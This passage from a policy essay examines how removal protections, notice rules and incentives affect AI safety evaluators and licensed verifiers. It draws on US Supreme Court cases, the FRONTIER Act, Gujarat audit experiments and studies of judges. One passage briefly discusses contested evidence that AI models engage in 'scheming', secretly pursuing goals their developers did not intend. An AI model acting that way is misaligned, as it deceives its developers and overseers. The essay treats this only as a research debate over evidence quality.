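The bill sets out the grounds for revocation in much more detail than the procedure. It provides for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary, who makes the decision. A developer subject to an emergency order gets a hearing at which the government must justify the order, but the bill provides no such hearing for an IVO. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, partly fills the gap. It normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before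 starting proceedings to withdraw the licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful conduct and for cases where public health or safety requires otherwise, and an Under Secretary who wants to move quickly against an AI safety reviewer could easily invoke safety. The IVO could still go to court, but its clients might leave before it won.

### What would happen to state audit laws

Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with approving auditors. Neither step by itself stops a company from dismissing an auditor. A state would need a separate rule for the companies to prevent that.

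The FRONTIER Act would make it very hard for a state to adopt removal protections for AI reviewers. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including outside auditing and verification. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois' SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. A state law that forbade a developer to dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome finding would clearly impose an obligation on the developer. California's laws on auditors would have a better chance of surviving to the extent that they regulate the auditors themselves.

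States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary contract law. An evaluator with a good termination clause could therefore sue in state court, but an evaluator without one would have no protection under state or federal law. If Congress wants to displace state audit rules, it has a stronger reason to include its own dismissal rule.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

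Congress can regulate how AI companies treat their contractors, but it has much less power to regulate how a president treats officials. For 91 years, the main authority for protecting officials was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). William Humphrey was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. He favoured the business-friendly approach of Herbert Hoover, who had appointed him. President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, dismissed him without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

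The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC mostly assisted Congress, by investigating and reporting, and the courts, by advising them, and so exercised no part of the president's own power. It also gave a practical reason that supports protecting any reviewer, and that the dissenters in 2026 quoted: someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

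In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democratic members. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

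Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are carried out. The president needs subordinates to do this, and voters can hold him responsible for their work only if he can dismiss them. Roberts read the debates of the first Congress as accepting this in 1789. The FTC makes binding rules, judges businesses in its own proceedings and sues them in court, under some 80 statutes. Roberts considered all this executive work, regardless of how the Court had described it in 1935. The Court overruled anything that remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except the point that a body with no executive power may fall outside the president's removal power.

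The majority also doubted that protected agencies were ever independent in the way their supporters imagined. Roberts argued that shielding an official from the president often makes the official more subservient to Congress. This is a fair point about AI reviewers too, because a government evaluator whom the president could not dismiss would still need Congress to pay for staff and computers.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution leaves removal largely to Congress and the president, who had been creating such agencies together for about 140 years. The FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement cases in 1935, so she did not think the earlier Court had misunderstood what it was protecting. She thought some decisions should depend on expertise and not only on who is in office, and gave nuclear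 energy and chemical safety as examples. Frontier AI would fit easily on that list.

The decision leaves room for some exceptions. The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. It repeated that the Federal Reserve might be different, and declined to decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. It also accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. It is less clear whether Congress may protect more junior officials. The dissent pointed out that as recently as 2020 the Court had recognised a separate exception for "inferior officers", whose work a superior directs. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, referred only to "principal" officers when describing the decision.

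### Why Lisa Cook kept her seat

The Court decided Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook's case on the same day. Roberts again wrote for the majority, this time joined by the three dissenters from *Slaughter* and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that the governors' for-cause protection is constitutional. It had already suggested a reason in *Slaughter*: the Federal Reserve may continue the tradition of the first two national banks, which influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control.

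The Court refused to lift an injunction that keeps Cook in office while her case continues, but it did not finally decide the case. Ballotpedia quotes Roberts as explaining that lifting the injunction would turn her protection "into little more than at-will employment", and warning that her final position will depend partly on the facts. Cook could therefore keep voting on interest rates during the dispute, just as an evaluator with a good contract would keep its access until an arbitrator ruled.

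Congress would struggle to extend the Federal Reserve's exception to an AI agency. The majority justifies that exception by history more than by a general belief that technical experts need independence, and software testing has no eighteenth-century precedent. An AI agency that licensed reviewers or ordered companies to change their models would resemble the FTC much more than the Federal Reserve.

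### Notice without a right to return

If Congress cannot limit the grounds for removal, it might still require the president to give notice and reasons. It has done this for the inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. The president can dismiss them for almost any reason, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed, case-specific explanation. The requirement is meant to discourage dismissals for reasons the president would be embarrassed to put in writing, and to give Congress a month to object.

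In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by short emails that referred to changing priorities. He did not give Congress the required notice or explanation. Eight of them sued. In September, Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, found that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight, because the president could send the required notice and lawfully remove them again after 30 days.

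Her reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, but it makes the duty to give notice rather weak. The inspectors general lost 30 days in office, and Congress lost a chance to ask questions before they left. Cook was in a better position because the statute protecting her also requires cause. The president cannot fix a defective dismissal just by giving her proper notice, since he must still show a serious enough reason for it.

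| Official | Protection in the statute | Reason given for the removal | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Humphrey, FTC, 1933 | Removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | None | Removal unlawful |
| Rebecca Slaughter, FTC, 2025 | The same | Inconsistent with the administration's priorities | Protection unconstitutional; she lost the post |
| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve, 2025 | Removal only "for cause" | Alleged false statements on mortgage documents | She stays in office while the case continues |
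| Inspectors general, 2025 | 30 days' notice and detailed reasons to Congress | Changing priorities | Dismissals unlawful; no reinstatement |

A notice rule still helps an AI reviewer if the notice period is long enough to finish a report. Thirty days would have let an inspector general complete a good deal of work. It would help a government evaluator even more if they had just finished testing a model, needed two weeks to write up the results, and kept access to them. But if a president ignores the rule, as Trump did, the reviewer loses that time, and a court can't restore it once the model is on sale.

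### What follows for CAISI and the Under Secretary

*Slaughter* does not change the legal position of the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Collin Burns had no legal protection from removal when the administration asked him to resign. The decision would matter more if Congress made CAISI permanent and tried to protect its director from removal, because the Constitution might not allow that protection.

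There are respectable legal arguments for and against a clause protecting CAISI's director from removal. CAISI cannot fine a company or halt a launch, so its director exercises far less power than an FTC commissioner. The director would also probably count as an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. But CAISI is part of an executive department and helps to carry out its policies. The majority's rule covers people within the president's "general administrative control", which describes someone who works for the Secretary of Commerce fairly well. Congress could reasonably try to enact the clause, but a director who relied on it might have to litigate up to the Supreme Court.

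The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be in a weaker position. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill sets no term of office and no limit on removal, so the Under Secretary would serve at will. Congress could add a for-cause clause. The official might qualify as an inferior officer because a department head makes the appointment, and the president could still remove the Secretary, who directs the official's work. But in 2020 the Court described the exception for inferior officers as applying to those with limited duties and no policymaking power. An Under Secretary who writes regulations and decides which reviewers may work in the industry has a lot of policymaking power.

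Financial auditing has been through a similar dispute. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could once remove the board's members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove the Commission's own members only for good cause as well. In 2010 the Court struck down this double protection. The board survived and still runs the audit licensing system, but the Commission can now remove its members at will.

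A third option is to put the reviewer in the legislative branch. The Comptroller General, who would study the IVO market under the FRONTIER Act, serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and the permitted grounds include permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance. These grounds cover several problems that a misconduct-only rule leaves out. A similar office could test AI models and report to Congress without conflicting with *Slaughter*, which accepts that Congress may have independent agencies to help with its own functions. It could not license IVOs or punish companies, because the Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. It would also need a way to get access to the models, because companies might not volunteer access to an office they could not influence.

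### Do private verifiers avoid the problem?

Andrew Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, sees the *Slaughter* decision as an opportunity. He has a stake in the question because he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model. He argues that deciding how much danger from AI is acceptable, and what happens to a company that exceeds it, is political and should stay with people who answer to voters. He would move the work of measuring what a model can do and how dangerous it is to competing private testers, which would report to CAISI. Since these testers would hold no public office, the president would have no power to dismiss them.

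This seems right as a matter of constitutional law. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act assesses and recommends. It can refer a danger to the government, but only the government can order a company to stop. Freedman also wants several institutions to receive the same findings, so that "no one office is a chokepoint". The bill goes some way towards this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive IVO reports and requiring companies to publish redacted versions. This would make it hard for an administration to suppress a finding it disliked.

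But the bill leaves verifiers open to political pressure through the office that issues their licences. Fathom praised the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The Under Secretary decides whether it has held up, and serves at the pleasure of the Secretary of Commerce, who serves at the pleasure of the president. A president who cannot dismiss a private verifier can therefore have the Under Secretary replaced by someone who will find grounds to revoke its licence.

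The Under Secretary could not revoke a licence simply because a report was inconvenient. Each of the six findings needs some basis in fact, and a court could overturn an arbitrary one. The ground on verified models would also be awkward to use against a strict IVO, because the administration would have to announce that a model the IVO had cleared was dangerous. Obsolete methods would make a better pretext, because AI changes so quickly that an official can nearly always find a test that is a year out of date. Judges reviewing the decision will probably defer to the official on a technical question they are poorly placed to answer.

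An administration could also act against IVOs without singling one out, because the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds that determine which companies must hire an IVO. The bill requires the thresholds to still cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and changes cannot come into force for at least 180 days. Within those limits, an Under Secretary who thought the risks exaggerated could raise the thresholds until fewer companies needed an IVO, and some IVOs would lose their clients even though they kept their licences.

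Private verifiers would still be better protected than FTC commissioners are now. A commissioner can be removed by a short email without any finding, whereas revocation requires stated grounds that a court can check. Freedman's preference for private verifiers is therefore reasonable, but his claim that tenure was "real on paper only" goes too far. He wrote it in the week that Cook's tenure kept her at the Federal Reserve, even though the president had been trying to remove her for ten months.

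Freedman also relies on competition to keep verifiers honest. He expects the verifiers that are best at identifying risks and finding affordable fixes to keep getting work, whoever is in the White House. He admits that competition can be abused and that accreditation could become a rubber stamp. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the companies choose their verifiers, and they have good reason to want affordable fixes but less reason to want a verifier that is very good at finding risks. Separating measurement from politics would still leave verifiers dependent on the companies that hire them. A rule on when those companies can dismiss them would do more to reduce that dependence than any change in the Under Secretary's status.

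### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's scientific panel of experts can alert the EU's AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. Members serve 24-month terms, and the implementing rules allow a member to be replaced if they can no longer contribute effectively.

This wording gives more weight to incapacity than most American removal clauses do. It covers an expert who is seriously ill and, on a natural reading, one whose knowledge is out of date. It might also cover a member who keeps making the same mistake, since bad advice is arguably not an effective contribution. But people who want a quick decision may also see a colleague as ineffective for being stubborn, unpopular or early to notice a danger.

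So the protection depends on who makes the judgement. The European Commission, which selects the members, appears to decide on replacements too. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the institution that receives a panel member's warnings also has a say in whether the member stays. An AI company that dislikes a panel member has to persuade the Commission to replace them. Retaliation is therefore much harder than in America, where a company that dislikes its IVO can hire another one. The protection is weaker for a member whose alert embarrasses the Commission itself, for example by suggesting that the AI Office had overlooked a dangerous model for months.

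With terms this short, the Commission could usually let a tiresome member's appointment lapse instead of using the replacement rule.

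## Does the threat of removal change what reviewers report?

Removal protections rest on the assumption that a reviewer who could lose the job over a finding will be tempted to soften it or leave it out. If reviewers report the same things whether or not anyone can dismiss them, strict grounds for removal only make bad reviewers harder to replace. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption in studies of pollution auditors in India, company auditors in Britain and the United States, and elected judges in Pennsylvania.

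### Why leave error and incapacity off the list?

A company has good reason to replace an evaluator who keeps making errors. The usual argument for forbidding it to do so is that anyone who dislikes a finding can call it an error. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument about judges in *Federalist 79* (1788), an essay supporting ratification of the US Constitution. Critics had complained that the Constitution didn't allow judges to be removed for "inability". Hamilton answered that people would either ignore such a provision or abuse it, because nobody knew how to measure "the faculties of the mind". He thought that any attempt to separate able judges from unable ones would mostly let people act on personal and party feeling.

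The same thing can happen when a contract lists error as a ground for dismissal, because a dispute about whether a model's safeguards work is then also a dispute about whether the evaluator may stay. The company may allege error sincerely, since people who have spent a year building safeguards may believe the evaluator is wrong to call them useless. Misconduct is harder to allege without evidence. The company has to point to something like a leaked file or a hidden shareholding, and an outsider can usually check whether it exists.

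The strength of the argument depends on whether anyone can show who was right in a dispute. Checking the logs settles a dispute over miscounted refusals, but there may be no accepted test of whether a vague description of a laboratory procedure would help a novice. Findings that could delay a launch are often just as hard to check, because they concern what might happen after release.

A contract could keep error as a ground for removal and rely on an independent arbitrator to tell errors from disagreements and reject pretexts. This works well for the miscounted refusals, but for the vague description the arbitrator has no better test than the two sides had. The evaluator knows this when writing the report, and even one who expects to win would rather avoid months of hearings.

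The case for leaving out incapacity is weaker, at least for illness. A five-month stay in hospital is easy to verify and has nothing to do with what the evaluator found. Hamilton himself made an exception for insanity, which he thought would disqualify a judge without an express rule. Outdated expertise is closer to what worried him. A company can say that an evaluator doesn't understand the newest models, which will often be partly true of everyone in the field.

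### When is it worth reporting bad news?

A reviewer who weighs the consequences will report an unwelcome finding if

V > q × L

where V is the value to the reviewer of reporting it, q is the chance that the report will cost them their position, and L is the loss if it does. V can include professional pride, a reputation for being right and the wish to avoid blame if the danger later becomes public. L can include income, access to models and future work.

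Suppose the value a reviewer places on reporting, V, is 10 and the loss from being removed, L, is 50, both invented numbers. If the probability that reporting leads to removal, q, is 0.3, the expected loss is 15, which is more than V, so the reviewer keeps quiet. If q is 0.05, the expected loss is 2.5 and the reviewer reports. The decision changes at q = 0.2, which is V divided by L. A contract that lets the company dismiss an evaluator for anything it calls an error might well leave q above 0.2. Limiting the grounds to misconduct and having an arbitrator decide could bring q below that threshold.

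This only works if the reviewer doesn't expect to be punished when the contract ends. Suppose strict grounds cut the chance of early removal to 0.05, but there is a 0.3 chance that the company will refuse to renew the contract because of the report. The overall chance of losing the position is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.3), or about 0.34. The expected loss is about 17, which is higher than the 15 at which the reviewer stayed silent before. Even if non-renewal is a smaller loss than early removal, say 30 instead of 50, the expected loss is still about 11, and the reviewer stays silent.

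Real reviewers have more choices than reporting a finding or keeping quiet. They can report a serious weakness as a moderate one, or move a result from the summary to an appendix. Some care so much about a finding that no realistic q would stop them from reporting it, and a few might gain from a public dismissal. Nobody has measured V, q or L for an AI evaluator, so the condition is mainly useful for working out what a rule or an experiment changes.

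### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on reviewers' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The factories choose and pay the auditors, who visit three times a year to take readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system for two years and left 240 under the ordinary rules.

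The new system changed four things, and each plausibly affects a different part of the reviewer's calculation:

| | Ordinary system | New system | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | Random assignment | Lowers q, since the factory cannot drop a strict auditor |
| Payment | The factory pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees | Lowers q, since the factory cannot withhold the fee |
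| Checking | Very little | Independent engineers repeat 20 percent of the readings, unannounced | Raises V, since false reports are easier to catch |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Raises V |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent readings put the figure at 59 percent. The auditors placed 73 percent of factories just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, when only 19 percent were in that range. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, and the average fee was well below that, so many auditors probably hadn't taken all the readings.

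Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a pollutant was within its limit. But they still reported 39 percent of factories as just below the particulate limit, when the true share was 14 percent. The factories responded by polluting less, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more violations when the researchers assigned them than when the factory hired them, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new scheme. The difference is statistically significant across all the audit reports, but when Duflo and colleagues use only the readings that engineers had repeated, it is similar in size and no longer significant.

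We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from factories losing the power to drop their auditors, because the four changes were made together. The other changes seem to have mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately in ordinary factories after engineers had checked their work, even though those factories still chose and paid them. But Duflo and colleagues argue that checking would do little by itself, because an auditor who wanted more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

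Auditors under the new system still faced consequences for getting things wrong. The regulator could revoke their certification, and in the second year the least accurate quarter earned a third less than the most accurate half. The experiment therefore supports taking the power of removal away from the company under review. It gives no reason to stop an independent authority from removing a reviewer for repeated errors, and if anything it suggests that consequences for inaccuracy help.

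The journal article says the findings may not apply to other sectors, but J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, says it is reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets. The article's caution seems right for AI evaluators, who differ from Gujarat's auditors in at least two ways.

Protecting METR and Apollo from removal might change their reports much less than the Gujarat reform changed those of private audit firms, because concern for their reputations may already discourage them from distorting results. The experiment covered small private firms, some of which sold reports for less than the measurements cost. A longer report on the same experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), explains that engineering colleges and similar institutions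 audit Gujarat's larger factories. Duflo and colleagues had no data on the accuracy of those audits, but they suspected that large, mostly nonprofit auditors cared more about their reputations and had less reason to distort results. METR and Apollo are more like the colleges than the small private firms.

AI reviews are also harder for someone else to check. In Gujarat, an engineer could sample the same chimney with the same equipment, typically about ten days after the auditor. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test if the company still has that version of the model and grants access. But no instrument can measure whether the safeguards are adequate, and a bonus for accuracy is hard to calculate without a true reading. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. The regulator in Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a handful of organisations have worked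 inside a frontier AI company.

The Gujarat government officially adopted the reform in January 2015, after the experiment, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. This suggests that a regulator found the reform workable, but it isn't further evidence that the reform makes auditors more honest.

### Do companies drop auditors to get a better opinion?

In Gujarat, the researchers inferred the pressure on auditors from the auditors' behavior, whereas research on company accounts looks directly at dismissals. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive is supposed to warn investors, and the company may look for another auditor who won't, a practice accountants call opinion shopping.

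The effect of a removal threat on what reviewers report is hard to detect. Companies that change auditors after a bad opinion often get another bad one, but such companies tend to be in trouble, so any auditor might warn about them. To see whether switching helped, we need to compare the new auditor's opinion with what the old one would have written if the company had kept it. In a hypothetical case where the old auditor had an 80 percent chance of issuing a warning and the new one has a 60 percent chance, the company will probably get another warning, but it was still right to think that switching would help.

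Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data to estimate this missing outcome. He predicted the opinion each company would have received if it had kept an auditor it dropped, or dropped one it kept. Those opposite choices would have led to worse opinions more often, so on average the companies' actual choices helped them. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to American companies and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. Those dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, which is consistent with managers reacting to the opinion they expected.

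This estimate is closer to direct evidence on removal than anything from Gujarat, because it concerns companies dismissing reviewers over opinions they expect to dislike. But it does not give us q, because the 17 percent is a share of dismissals, while q is the chance that an auditor who plans to give a bad opinion will be dismissed for it. By this estimate, about five in six dismissals also have some other explanation. And it measures how companies use the power to dismiss, but not how many of the remaining auditors softened their opinions to avoid being dismissed themselves.

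Replacing a reviewer can also make reviews worse even if no one softens their findings. *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (Lennox, 1998) studied British companies from 1987 to 1994 and found that switching auditors made audit reports less accurate because new auditors knew less about the company. An AI evaluator who has spent months learning how a company trains and monitors its models would be at least as hard to replace.

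Later research is divided on whether opinion shopping is harmful. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes research in which it worked for financially troubled companies, probably at investors' expense. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* finds that companies also shop successfully for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly where audit firms compete hard for clients. This finding counts against Freedman's hope that competition will keep AI verifiers honest.

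*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) is more favourable to the companies. It studied American clients that switched offices within the same audit firm. Those that avoided a warning this way tended to be at low risk of bankruptcy, and they chose offices with few false alarms. Their later accounts were also of higher quality than those of clients that tried to avoid a warning and failed. Many of them seem to have left an auditor who would have issued a mistaken warning. A rule against every change of auditor after an unwelcome opinion would have kept them with that auditor.

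Researchers can separate the two kinds of switch because they can later check whether the company went bankrupt. An AI evaluator's warning may never be tested by events. If the company fixes the safeguards after the warning, no attack occurs, and if it ignores the warning, there may still be no attack for years. When an AI evaluator is dismissed, outsiders will therefore find it much harder to tell a pretext from a sensible correction, which strengthens Hamilton's case for keeping error off the list.

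American law lets companies change auditors but requires them to disclose the change publicly. A listed company must file a notice within four business days when its auditor resigns, refuses to stand for re-election or is dismissed, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. Guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says the company must also disclose any disagreements with the auditor during its two most recent financial years and the months since.

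An earlier version of this rule was already in force in the late 1990s, so it did not prevent the opinion shopping that Lennox estimated. Disclosure probably discourages some dismissals, but we can't tell from the 17 percent estimate how many, since there was no comparable group of companies without the rule. The rule also covers only financial auditors. Under it, a publicly traded AI company would have to announce that it had dismissed its auditor after a dispute over revenue, but not that it had dropped METR after a dispute over bioweapons. Extending the rule to AI evaluators would add little burden, and it would help most with non-renewal, which a list of permitted grounds for removal can't cover.

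### Judges facing a vote

Pennsylvania's trial judges are a useful test of the threat of non-renewal. Voters elect them to ten-year terms. At the end of each term, a judge faces a retention vote with no opponent and needs more "yes" than "no" votes to stay. Because the terms are long and sitting judges rarely lose, they should be about as free from pressure as any elected official can be.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. They found that sentences became significantly longer as the judge's next vote approached, and attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of additional prison time to this effect, or roughly 30 to 45 days per case if spread evenly. Judges in the same district often faced votes in different years, so a general change in crime or attitudes to punishment can't easily explain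 the pattern.

They argue that judges become harsher because voters hear more about lenient sentences than excessive ones. Voters know very little about their judges, so a single publicised case can decide a vote. If a judge gives a short sentence and the offender commits another crime, the victims' families, the police and the press have reasons to publicise the sentence. An excessive sentence attracts much less attention, since nearly every convict claims to have received one and proof of a wrongful punishment usually takes years to emerge. Judges therefore become harsher before a vote even if they were already as harsh as the voters wanted.

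AI companies also notice false alarms much more easily than missed dangers, since a false alarm delays a launch while a missed danger may take years to appear. If evaluators respond to the threat of non-renewal as the judges did, they will gradually become more lenient.

Huber and Gordon cite Aspin and Hall's survey of 645 judges in ten states, which concluded that retention votes shaped judges' behaviour even though few expected to lose. Similarly, in the reviewer's calculation, a small q multiplied by a large L can still exceed V. A low rate of removal is also poor evidence of independence, because judges who always do what voters want would keep their seats too. We should therefore be careful about treating METR's continued work at Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence of its independence, although its published criticism of both companies makes complete obedience implausible.

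The study is limited evidence about the threat of removal. It compares judges early and late in their terms, not judges who could be dismissed on different grounds, and voters could not remove them mid-term. It also doesn't show which sentences were right. A judge who became harsher before a vote may have been giving in to pressure or correcting earlier leniency, and there is no independent measure of the right sentence that would show which.

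Other researchers have found similar cycles in Washington State, North Carolina and Kansas, but electoral pressure doesn't affect all judges equally. According to Berdejo and Yuchtman (2012), Lim found that Kansas judges in counties with party elections sentenced differently from those who faced retention votes. Lim attributed this partly to the elections and partly to the judges' own preferences. *Electoral Connection in Court* reports that judges whose districts had become more conservative did not change their sentencing and won re-election less often. Some reviewers evidently keep to their views even when this makes them more likely to be replaced by someone more accommodating.

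Unlike an evaluator on a six-week pilot, a judge with a ten-year term at least has several years when the next vote is far away.

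## Does protection from removal keep poor judgement in place?

A Pennsylvania judge who won't face a vote for another eight years can ignore public opinion, but can also keep making the same mistakes for that long. Any rule that doesn't allow removal for error or incapacity has this drawback.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluator who misses a danger may let a company release a model that helps someone shut down a hospital's computers. One who raises a false alarm delays a useful product and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. A strict list of grounds for removal keeps both evaluators in their jobs, though the company will usually object only to the one who raises the false alarm.

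Competent people make a lot of mistakes in this field. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool to check the tasks in 168 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure AI models. The tool found critical problems, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answers marked as correct, in more than a quarter of the tasks. Experts who reviewed its results found them reliable. A faulty task doesn't always change a test's overall conclusion. Specialists write many of these tasks, so a mistake in one is poor evidence that its author is incompetent.

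A reviewer can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate measurements. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model answers 90 percent of a set of legal questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations in drafts from an AI research tool. Together, these results don't show that lawyers who check the model's work will let very few mistakes through. The first test gave the model the legal texts it needed, so it didn't measure whether the model could find them. The second counted only fabricated citations, so the lawyers may have missed other defects. A safety reviewer could make the same kind of mistake by combining a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests with a separate test of how well a filter catches harmful answers.

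False alarms can be even harder to identify. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that the evidence for AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, is often anecdotal, that researchers publish much of it in blog posts, and that none of the main papers it discusses seemed to have gone through formal peer review. It compares this work to early research on whether apes could learn language, which lost credibility because it relied on anecdotes. One of its examples is a research note by Apollo Research, which now works inside OpenAI. The paper praises Apollo for labelling the note as work in progress, but complains that others cite such notes as firmer evidence than they are.

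This criticism doesn't show that any particular warning about scheming was false, and there is no agreed test for deciding this. If OpenAI could dismiss Apollo for error, it could cite a serious academic paper to justify doing so. But if OpenAI had no such power and the critics were right, Apollo could go on raising false alarms.

### Why AI may make the problem worse

Expertise in testing AI goes out of date quickly, because a test that was hard for last year's models may be too easy to reveal anything about this year's. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a small example. To test how well AI systems review psychology papers, the researchers inserted 100 errors, ten per paper. The models did so well that the test was useless, so the researchers replaced the errors with harder ones, some made by deleting a sentence that readers needed. An evaluator who doesn't notice that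 a test has become too easy will keep reporting results that mean very little, and one who has a five-year contract and can be removed only on strict grounds could do so for years.

There are also few people who could replace a dismissed reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that the field needs a large and varied pool of qualified auditors, partly because relying on the same few creates a single point of failure. When only a handful of organisations do this work, one with poor judgement may review a large share of frontier models. But a company that dismisses that organisation may not find a better one.

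Findings about AI may also never be verified, as the comparison with bankruptcy warnings showed. A reviewer who is usually wrong about misuse could therefore keep a good reputation for a long time.

The shortage of reviewers and the lack of verification also make incompetence hard to prove. We usually judge professionals by comparing their results with their colleagues' results or with later events. But the handful of evaluators use different methods at different companies, so we have no normal error rate to compare anyone with, and many errors never come to light because there are no later events to check against. Even the evaluator's name is sometimes confidential, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, so a company may hire an evaluator without knowing that it made serious mistakes elsewhere.

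Planted errors could help here too. Someone could build a model with a hidden weakness and see whether the evaluator finds it. But as *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* acknowledges, this method measures only the errors a reviewer misses, so an evaluator who called every model dangerous would get a perfect score.

### How many errors show that a reviewer is incompetent?

An example with invented numbers shows how much we can learn from a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose that one reviewer in ten is incompetent, that competent reviewers get 10 percent of their findings wrong, and that incompetent ones get 40 percent wrong. Suppose also that errors are independent and that all of them are discovered.

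Out of 1,000 reviewers, 900 are competent and 100 are not. On their first finding, 90 of the competent reviewers and 40 of the incompetent ones make an error. So only 40 of the 130 who make an error, or 31 percent, are incompetent. A company that dismissed everyone who made an error on their first finding would mostly dismiss competent people.

A longer record is much more informative. Over 20 findings, an incompetent reviewer makes about eight errors and a competent one about two. Even five findings can be enough to tell them apart. The middle column of the table shows the chance that a reviewer is incompetent, given an honest count of their errors. The last column shows the same chance when the company counts all the real errors and also a third of the correct findings, because it disagrees with them.

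| Errors counted in five findings | Chance of incompetence, honest count | Chance of incompetence, company's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 2 | 35% | 7% |
| 3 | 76% | 14% |
| 4 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 46% |

A reviewer with an honest count of exactly three errors in five findings is probably incompetent. But if the company counts three errors in five, the chance that the reviewer is incompetent is only 14 percent, because the company now finds fault with 40 percent of a competent reviewer's work, which is as often as an incompetent reviewer really errs. Even a reviewer whom the company faults on all five findings is slightly more likely to be competent than not.

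The company could also undercount. If it overlooks missed dangers, an evaluator who wrongly clears model after model will have a spotless record.

Now suppose the count is honest again, but only one error in four comes to light. Over 20 findings, an incompetent reviewer will typically have two known errors, as many as a competent reviewer would have if every error came to light. Given that record, the chance that the reviewer is incompetent is only 30 percent. If every error came to light, the same reviewer would typically have eight known errors, and the chance would be 98 percent. Building a case also takes much longer. At ten findings a year, an incompetent reviewer would on average reach a third known error after nine months if every error came to light, but after three years if one in four did.

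These results depend on the inputs. If three reviewers in ten were incompetent, which is possible in a new field with few formal qualifications, an error on the first finding would raise the chance of incompetence to 63 percent. The calculation also treats errors as independent. The evaluator whose scoring program miscounted refusals in three reviews made one programming mistake, so those three errors are weaker evidence about general competence than three unrelated ones would be, though they are some evidence about whether the evaluator listens to warnings.

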